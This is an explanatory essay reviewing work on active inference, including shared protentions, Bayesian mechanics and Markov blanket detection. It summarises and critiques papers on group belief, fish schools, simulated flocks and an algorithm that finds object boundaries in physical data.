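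### Husserl's account of the present

According to the white paper, shared goals come from shared generative models. Albarracin and colleagues examine one part of what is shared, the group members' expectations about what will happen next. They start from the work of Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the descriptive study of first-person experience.

Husserl held that our experience of the present always includes what has just passed and what is about to come. Someone listening to a tune hears the current note (the "primal impression"), still has a sense of the note that just ended ("retention"), and expects the next one ("protention"). Protention is why a wrong note is jarring even to someone who wasn't consciously predicting anything. Retention and protention are part of hearing the tune, unlike remembering last week's concert or imagining next week's.

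Albarracin and colleagues map this onto active inference, treating primal impressions as new data and retentions as what the agent has taken into its model from earlier data. They place the content of protentions mainly in the model's parameters, as implicit knowledge. In the rain example, that content would be closer to the 0.9 that links rain to wet ground than to an explicit forecast of wet ground tomorrow.

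They introduce "shared protentions" as their own, "somewhat idiosyncratic" usage. Albarracin had already led a 2022 paper that mapped Husserl's ideas onto active inference, with Ramstead as one of three co-authors.

### Two people carrying a table

The mathematics comes from category theory, which studies objects through the relations between them and how those relations combine. The following example, which isn't from the paper, applies it to two people carrying a table through a doorway.

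The first step is to describe each person by their possible actions and the inputs that each action makes available. Suppose the person in front can look ahead and find the doorway clear or blocked, or look back and find their partner ready, tired or slipping. As a polynomial, this is

p = y² + y³

Each term represents an action, and its exponent is the number of possible inputs after that action. The available inputs can therefore depend on what the agent does, so an agent that looks back can no longer see the doorway. In the usual description of a Markov blanket, the same inputs are available whatever the agent does.

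The person behind can push or wait, and in either case the table feels steady or tilts. That gives q = 2y². To describe the pair, we combine every action of one with every action of the other and multiply the numbers of inputs:

p ⊗ q = 2y⁴ + 2y⁶

Two of the four joint actions have four possible joint inputs each, and the other two have six each. Each carrier's model covers both people's actions and how the surroundings respond to them. If the surroundings follow a fixed rule that picks one joint input for each joint action, there are 4 × 4 × 6 × 6 = 576 possible rules. Albarracin and colleagues also allow random responses.

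Nothing so far makes the two people agree. For that, the paper uses sheaves, which are a way of combining local information. Let U be the region that the front carrier's view covers, V the region that the other's covers, and s_U and s_V the two views. They fit together if they match where the regions overlap:

s_U = s_V on U ∩ V

Exactly one combined view of the whole region then agrees with both. Suppose the front carrier knows about the doorway and the room beyond, and the other carrier knows about the doorway and the hall behind. Their views combine if both expect the table to turn left at the doorway, but not if one expects left and the other right, in which case we can see where they disagree.

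Albarracin and colleagues say that agents share protentions when such a combined view exists and the agents have suitable models. The "consensus topos" is a mathematical universe built from the combined view, with its own logic. When the views don't fit together, existing methods can bring them closer. For instance, carriers who expect turns of 30 and 10 degrees might both move towards 20.

One attraction is that the carriers don't need identical beliefs, since each can know things about their own end that the other doesn't. But they can also agree and be wrong, as when both expect to turn left and the room is on the right. The paper says at one point that the consensus topos may represent the external world, but the mathematics supports only its later, more cautious claim that the topos may be the agents' socially constructed understanding of that world.

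### What the reviewers asked

In the published peer review, the first reviewer liked the paper but found "no empirical investigation or evidence whatsoever". Albarracin and colleagues largely agreed, and added a statement that the proposal "does not provide a specific testable model yet".

In their preprint, Albarracin and colleagues said that "shared" could mean either matching protentions in people who aren't interacting or a belief that belongs to the group as a whole. The second reviewer asked what the word meant, and whether two people far apart who reach for a cookie at the same moment share a protention. In the published version, Albarracin and colleagues dropped both senses and said that the content of the anticipation has to be shared. This may not exclude the cookie case, where the content may match although neither person knows about the other.

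The same reviewer asked why category theory was necessary when hierarchical active inference can already model groups. Albarracin and colleagues answered that the classic framework focuses on one agent and its environment, and can't rigorously describe how compatible beliefs produce shared protentions. The reviewer accepted the revisions.

This answer is only partly convincing. *Interactive inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) had already used active inference to simulate two agents who must agree on whether to press a red or a blue button. Each infers the joint goal from the other's movements, and an agent that knows the goal will choose a movement that takes more effort to make its intention easier to read. Category theory may add a general test of whether many partial views fit together, but the shared protentions paper doesn't apply that test to any group, real or simulated.

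The third reviewer also asked what category theory was "buying us", and the authors conceded that they had justified its use poorly in the first version. The reviewer added that the issue was a festschrift, a collection in honour of Friston, and that it was hard to say much beyond "accept" when Friston was among the authors. Publication is therefore weaker evidence of the paper's merits than usual.

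### Noumenal Labs turns to physics

The 2025 white paper from Ramstead's new company, Noumenal Labs, is more about what agents' models should contain than how agents communicate. Ramstead and colleagues argue that machines will understand us only if their representations have the same basis as ours. They think that basis is the physical world at human scale. They consider language a poor basis because most species manage without it and people's explanations of their own behaviour are often unreliable.

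They propose building models out of objects. A model could represent a basketball by how it bounces and how one can hold or throw it, and ignore its molecules. The states at an object's boundary, its Markov blanket, would determine what type of object it is. The models would describe interactions in a common format, as mechanics does with forces, so that a system could predict what happens when two familiar objects meet for the first time. Agents would then design experiments to test their models, as scientists do.

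The argument for this approach starts from Bayesian mechanics, according to which anything that persists must come to model its environment. That claim also covers bacteria and stones, so it is too general to favour objects over other kinds of model. The practical advantages of reusable parts support the approach better, but the white paper reports no experiments. It also suggests applications in finance, where it is much less obvious what the objects would be. Systems trained largely on text have become much better at physics since early 2025, so the unreliability of language may matter less than Ramstead and colleagues expected.

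They hope that common ground between people and machines will let machines help us "without replacing us". But they also want to automate scientific discovery and engineering, which people now do for a living, and they don't explain what would keep those people from being replaced.

The white paper still uses active inference, Markov blankets and Bayesian mechanics, and cites *On Bayesian Mechanics* for its central argument. It doesn't use the terms "variational ecology", "ecosystem of intelligence", "shared intelligence" or "shared protentions". It retains the idea from the VERSES years that agents need a common way of representing the world, but omits the communication protocol.

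## Who uses these terms now, in AI and in cognitive science?

In July 2026, OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly works, listed 11 citations of the shared protentions paper, which came out in March 2024. That is a small number, and we have to read the citing papers to find out whether the term is useful, because a paper that builds a model of shared protentions counts the same as one in which an original author mentions the phrase in passing. The count also misses people who borrow the idea under another name.

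Of the four terms, "Bayesian mechanics" is used most in recent research, mainly by specialists in active inference. Many of them have written with Ramstead or Friston.

### Four co-authors

Albarracin, the first author of the shared protentions paper, works on how groups of agents form beliefs. *A Variational Approach to Scripts* (2021), written with Constant, Friston and Ramstead, treats a cultural group as people who share expectations about appropriate behaviour. In a restaurant, for example, everyone expects to order before eating. *Belief Sharing: A Blessing or a Curse* (2024), by Çatal, Albarracin and others, found that agents that simply pass on their current beliefs can end up in echo chambers. This is close to the double-counting problem that the ecosystems white paper left open. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), by Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, cites the echo-chamber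 result in its framework for cooperation between agents. Albarracin also led a 2023 proposal for explainable AI, in which a system keeps an explicit model of its own decision-making that people can inspect.

Sakthivadivel has supplied much of the mathematics of Bayesian mechanics. *On Bayesian Mechanics* relies on his proof about large, sparsely connected systems in *Weak Markov Blankets* (2022). *A Worked Example of the Bayesian Mechanics of Classical Objects* (2022) applies the theory to ordinary physical objects, and a 2024 paper with Ramstead and Friston applies it to systems out of equilibrium. Ramstead drew on both papers for the algorithm described below.

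Constant has moved from studying niches to studying social and legal rules. *Regimes of Expectations* (2019), with Ramstead, Veissière and Friston, is about social conformity. People stop at a red light because it signals what they are obliged to do, and Constant and colleagues call this kind of information "deontic value". *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (2024), which Ramstead also co-wrote, sketches a way to turn legislation into rules that a self-driving car could compute, using California's Vehicle Code as the example. The method combines language models, expert systems and Bayesian networks, so it doesn't depend on the free energy principle being right.

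Hesp began as a critic, in the 2018 commentary that questioned whether societies could have Markov blankets. By 2019, Hesp was first author of a book chapter on nested living systems with Ramstead, Constant, Badcock, Kirchhoff and Friston. *Deeply Felt Affect* (2021), again with Ramstead and Friston, models good and bad feelings as an agent's running estimate of how well its own plans are working. *Sophisticated Inference* (2021), which Hesp wrote with Friston and three others, describes agents that plan by considering how their beliefs would change after each possible action. The "sophisticated" stage in the white paper's roadmap refers to the same kind of planning.

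### What does a group believe?

Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) use the phrase "shared protentions" once in *As One and Many*, while reviewing earlier work. They also cite the ecosystems white paper for the point that active inference may apply to mixed groups of people and machines. Their experiments use neither idea. Two of the paper's seven authors, Heins and Friston, also co-wrote *On Bayesian Mechanics*.

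The experiments examine how a group's beliefs and preferences relate to those of its members if the group counts as an agent, a question that matters for variational ecology. In the preprint version, *As One and Many* (2024), between 4 and 100 agents play a slot machine with three arms. One arm gives the usually preferred outcome with probability 0.8, and the other two each give it with probability 0.2. An extra agent, which serves as the group's sensory states, passes each outcome to the players, who vote for an arm. Another extra agent, which serves as the group's active states, picks the group's move from the votes.

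The researchers then treat the group as a single player and estimate its "action precision" from its moves, much as psychologists would with a human subject. A player with high precision nearly always picks the arm it expects to be best, while one with very low precision picks at random.

When the players were identical and the last agent chose an arm in proportion to the votes, the group had the same precision as its members, which follows from the voting rule. But when the last agent always chose the arm with the most votes, the group became much more decisive than its members. With two options, for example, 101 voters who each pick the better one with probability 0.6 will produce a majority for it about 98% of the time. When the players wanted different outcomes, their votes worked against each other and the group looked indecisive, so someone who saw only its moves could mistake the disagreement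 for indifference.

So we can't infer the members' preferences from the group's behaviour, even in a very simple case. But Waade and colleagues built the Markov blanket into the group from the start and gave the players accurate beliefs about the odds. Their experiments therefore don't show how a real group would acquire a boundary or learn something together.

### Fish that follow the shade

Heins (2026) makes much more use of the term "Bayesian mechanics" in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*. The paper simulates schools of golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water. A school can follow a moving patch of shade, although no single fish can tell in which direction the water gets darker. In the simulation, which follows an earlier model of these schools, each fish slows down in darker water, stays near its neighbours and turns the way they turn.

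Heins asks what we would have to suppose the school believes for its movements to make sense. The evidence comes from differences in speed. For two nearby fish, i and j,

v_i − v_j ≈ κ θ · (x_i − x_j)

Here v is a fish's speed, x is its position, and θ is the gradient, meaning the direction and rate at which the water darkens. The number κ is negative and measures how strongly darkness slows a fish. If κ is −1, and a fish 10 units to the right of another swims 2 units slower, then darkness rises by 0.2 per unit to the right. Working out whether the water also gets darker towards the top of the map requires a third fish, off the line through these two. Combining these differences across the school gives a probability distribution over gradients, which Heins interprets as the school's belief.

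In schools of 64, the average cosine of the angle between the inferred and true gradients was 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. In schools of 256 it was 0.54, probably because a large school covers water that darkens in several directions. When Heins shuffled the speeds among nearby fish, accuracy fell to almost zero, so the estimate depends on which fish is where. The local estimates became overconfident as schools grew. With 128 fish, the squared error averaged about three times what the stated uncertainty implied.

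This is a much more informative use of Bayesian mechanics than saying that stones minimise free energy, because it could have failed. Heins says that wrong gradient directions or uncertainty that doesn't track the errors would count against the account. In the larger schools, uncertainty already tracks the errors fairly poorly.

The belief also remains an outside description, which Heins computes from the positions and speeds of the fish. Heins acknowledges that a direct test would require finding physical quantities in the school that correspond to the belief and change as inference requires. A fitted formula explains about 90% of the variation in how well simulated schools of different sizes find the shade. But the formula uses the true gradient, and Heins chose the model's settings partly by how well the formula fitted the same simulations.

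### A flock and a predator

A similar study from outside Ramstead's group of co-authors uses none of the four terms. In *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025) ask whether a flock can have knowledge that its individual birds lack. All three work at Italy's National Research Council, and Pezzulo co-wrote a textbook on active inference with Friston. Their argument relies on nested Markov blankets, but they don't cite Ramstead's 2018 or 2019 papers on them. They cite other papers he co-wrote, including those on niche construction and federated inference.

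The researchers put 100 simulated birds on a 10 × 10 grid, each facing one of four directions. Each bird infers its heading from its eight neighbours, and over time their headings align. To identify the flock's blanket, the researchers link birds that have recently flown in the same direction, then find the birds on the line dividing the resulting groups. They normally count a fixed share of the birds, those closest to the line, as the blanket, so the method would find one in almost any arrangement. They don't separately check that the inside and outside are independent given the blanket.

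A predator appears for one step at step 5, when the birds are still disorganised, and again at step 35, when they have formed a large flock. Birds that notice it flee in random directions, and their alarm spreads to their neighbours. The birds' alignment collapsed sooner after the second attack. Maisto and colleagues suggest that information may travel more efficiently through a flock, but the alarm followed the same rules both times, and the birds had more alignment to lose in the second attack.

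"Synergy" is information that two birds carry together but neither carries alone. Suppose two birds face the same way whenever the predator is in the north, and different ways whenever it is in the south. You can work out where the predator is by comparing their headings, but not from either heading alone. Across 1,000 runs and all 4,950 pairs of birds, average synergy about the predator's position rose above chance after the second attack but not after the first. Among adjacent birds, it rose above chance after both attacks.

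The arrangement of the flock therefore contains information that individual birds lack. It's less clear that the flock "knows" this information, since only the researchers combined the headings. Heins makes the related criticism that the study measures signs of joint computation without identifying a generative model for the flock.

### Machine learning, engineering and policy

The four terms seem to be rare in mainstream machine learning and AI safety writing, though some engineers use the wider theory. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) describes active inference for networks of devices that have different sensors and must work out a shared model of their surroundings by communicating with their neighbours. This is close to what Friston and colleagues wanted from an ecosystem of intelligence, but engineers have long worked on getting networks of sensors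 to agree, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

The phrase "ecosystems of intelligence" also appears in policy writing. Brookings' *Three principles for growing an AI ecosystem* uses it for "thousands or even millions of intelligent communities" that control their own data and own a meaningful share of AI infrastructure. Like the white paper, it looks beyond a single general AI system, but it focuses more on ownership and self-government than on passing beliefs. The phrase is also ordinary enough that people could easily arrive at it independently.

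Uptake has probably been limited partly because machine-learning researchers tend to adopt methods that do well on tasks they already care about. Most of the work above consists of small simulations that its authors designed themselves. A tool that worked on other people's data would be more persuasive.

### Finding Markov blankets in data

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), Jeff Beck (Noumenal Labs and Duke University) and Ramstead try to build an algorithm that finds Markov blankets from measurements of many small parts, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse. Most earlier research on the free energy principle assumed that a blanket existed and specified where it was.

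Every microscopic element has a Markov blanket at every moment, so there are far too many blankets. Beck and Ramstead therefore add a rule from outside the free energy principle and choose the boundaries that give the simplest description of the whole system's behaviour. They also let boundaries move and change their material. This answers critics who said that blankets can't describe flames or organisms, which constantly exchange matter with their surroundings.

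The algorithm summarises the environment, the boundary and the object with three small sets of numbers, s, b and z. Leaving out constants, their values at the next time step are

s′ = A_ss s + A_sb b + noise

b′ = A_bs s + A_bb b + A_bz z + noise

z′ = A_zb b + A_zz z + noise

The algorithm learns the matrices A from the data. Since z is missing from the first equation and s from the last, the object and the environment can affect each other only through the boundary. The fitting then works roughly like this:

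1. Give each small part a label at each time step: environment, boundary or object. A part can't go straight from environment to object.
2. Estimate s, b and z from the parts with the matching labels.
3. Update the matrices, and revise each label according to which set of numbers best explains that part's behaviour.
4. Repeat, so that the evidence lower bound rises.

Beck and Ramstead ran this at least ten times for each of four simulated systems and kept the run with the highest bound.

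The simplest system was Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. An older method that assumes fixed blankets always picked out an object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object and the resting balls as the environment, and balls briefly joined the boundary during collisions. Its second most common labelling had the resting balls as the boundary between the balls swinging on either side. Both labellings seem reasonable.

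The algorithm labelled the flame on the burning fuse as an object that moved along the fuse and disappeared when the fire went out. Some runs gave less sensible answers, such as treating the burnt section as the object, but those runs had lower bounds. Surprisingly, the environment's variables tracked the flame's position better than the flame's internal variables did. Beck and Ramstead connect this result with work on niches and cite the variational ecology paper, but they don't use the term "variational ecology".

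The third system was the Lorenz attractor, a set of equations whose solution circles one region for a while and then switches to another. The algorithm labeled one region "object", the other "environment" and the crossing "boundary". These labels divide the motion usefully, but they stretch the idea of an object, because only one point is moving.

The last test was an artificial-life simulation in which particles gather into something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects, and the algorithm found five: the initial disorder, an early membrane, a later, more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. Some of these are stages of the same part, so the algorithm seems to find kinds of behaviour as much as separate things.

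The vocabulary has therefore led to working code, which Beck and Ramstead have made public and which gives mostly sensible labels. But they judge the results mainly by whether the labels match human intuition, and they compare the algorithm with another method only on Newton's cradle. They also say the algorithm "cannot be relied upon for prediction". Its equations are linear, so it treats any nonlinear behaviour as noise, and without new data its labels soon drift towards being equally likely. This is a serious limitation because they argue that a good label helps us predict what a thing will do.

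At least one researcher has already built on the algorithm. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, adapts it to product design. Designers usually decide to make a cup and then adjust its shape, but Possati wants to infer what kind of surface is needed from physical data and a list of requirements. The adapted algorithm subtracts a penalty for each requirement that the design misses:

penalty = w × max(0, |φ − τ| − ε)

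Here φ is the value the model predicts, τ is the target, ε is the tolerance and w is the requirement's weight. Suppose the outside of a cup should be within 3 degrees of 40 °C and the model predicts 48 °C. With a weight of 2, the penalty is 2 × (8 − 3) = 10.

When the data are weak, the requirements largely determine the type of boundary. The result is then partly a choice rather than a discovery about the object, though that may suit a designer. Possati calls the work a proof of concept and demonstrates it in simulation. He uses "Bayesian mechanics" as a name for the background theory, but the algorithm produces the results.

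### Ramstead's own assessment

In the abstract for a lecture at the University of Twente on 17 September 2026, Ramstead concedes that the free energy principle has "yet to live up to the hype". The abstract lists claims that the principle is an empirical principle, a mathematical theory of every thing, a metaphysics of mind and a theory of consciousness. Ramstead finds it difficult to see how all of these could be true at once.

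The abstract ends with the question of whether the principle is "too good to be true, or too true to be good". The second possibility seems more serious. If a principle holds for everything that lasts, we can't use it to choose which of many possible boundaries to draw, and Beck and Ramstead had to look elsewhere for a rule for choosing.
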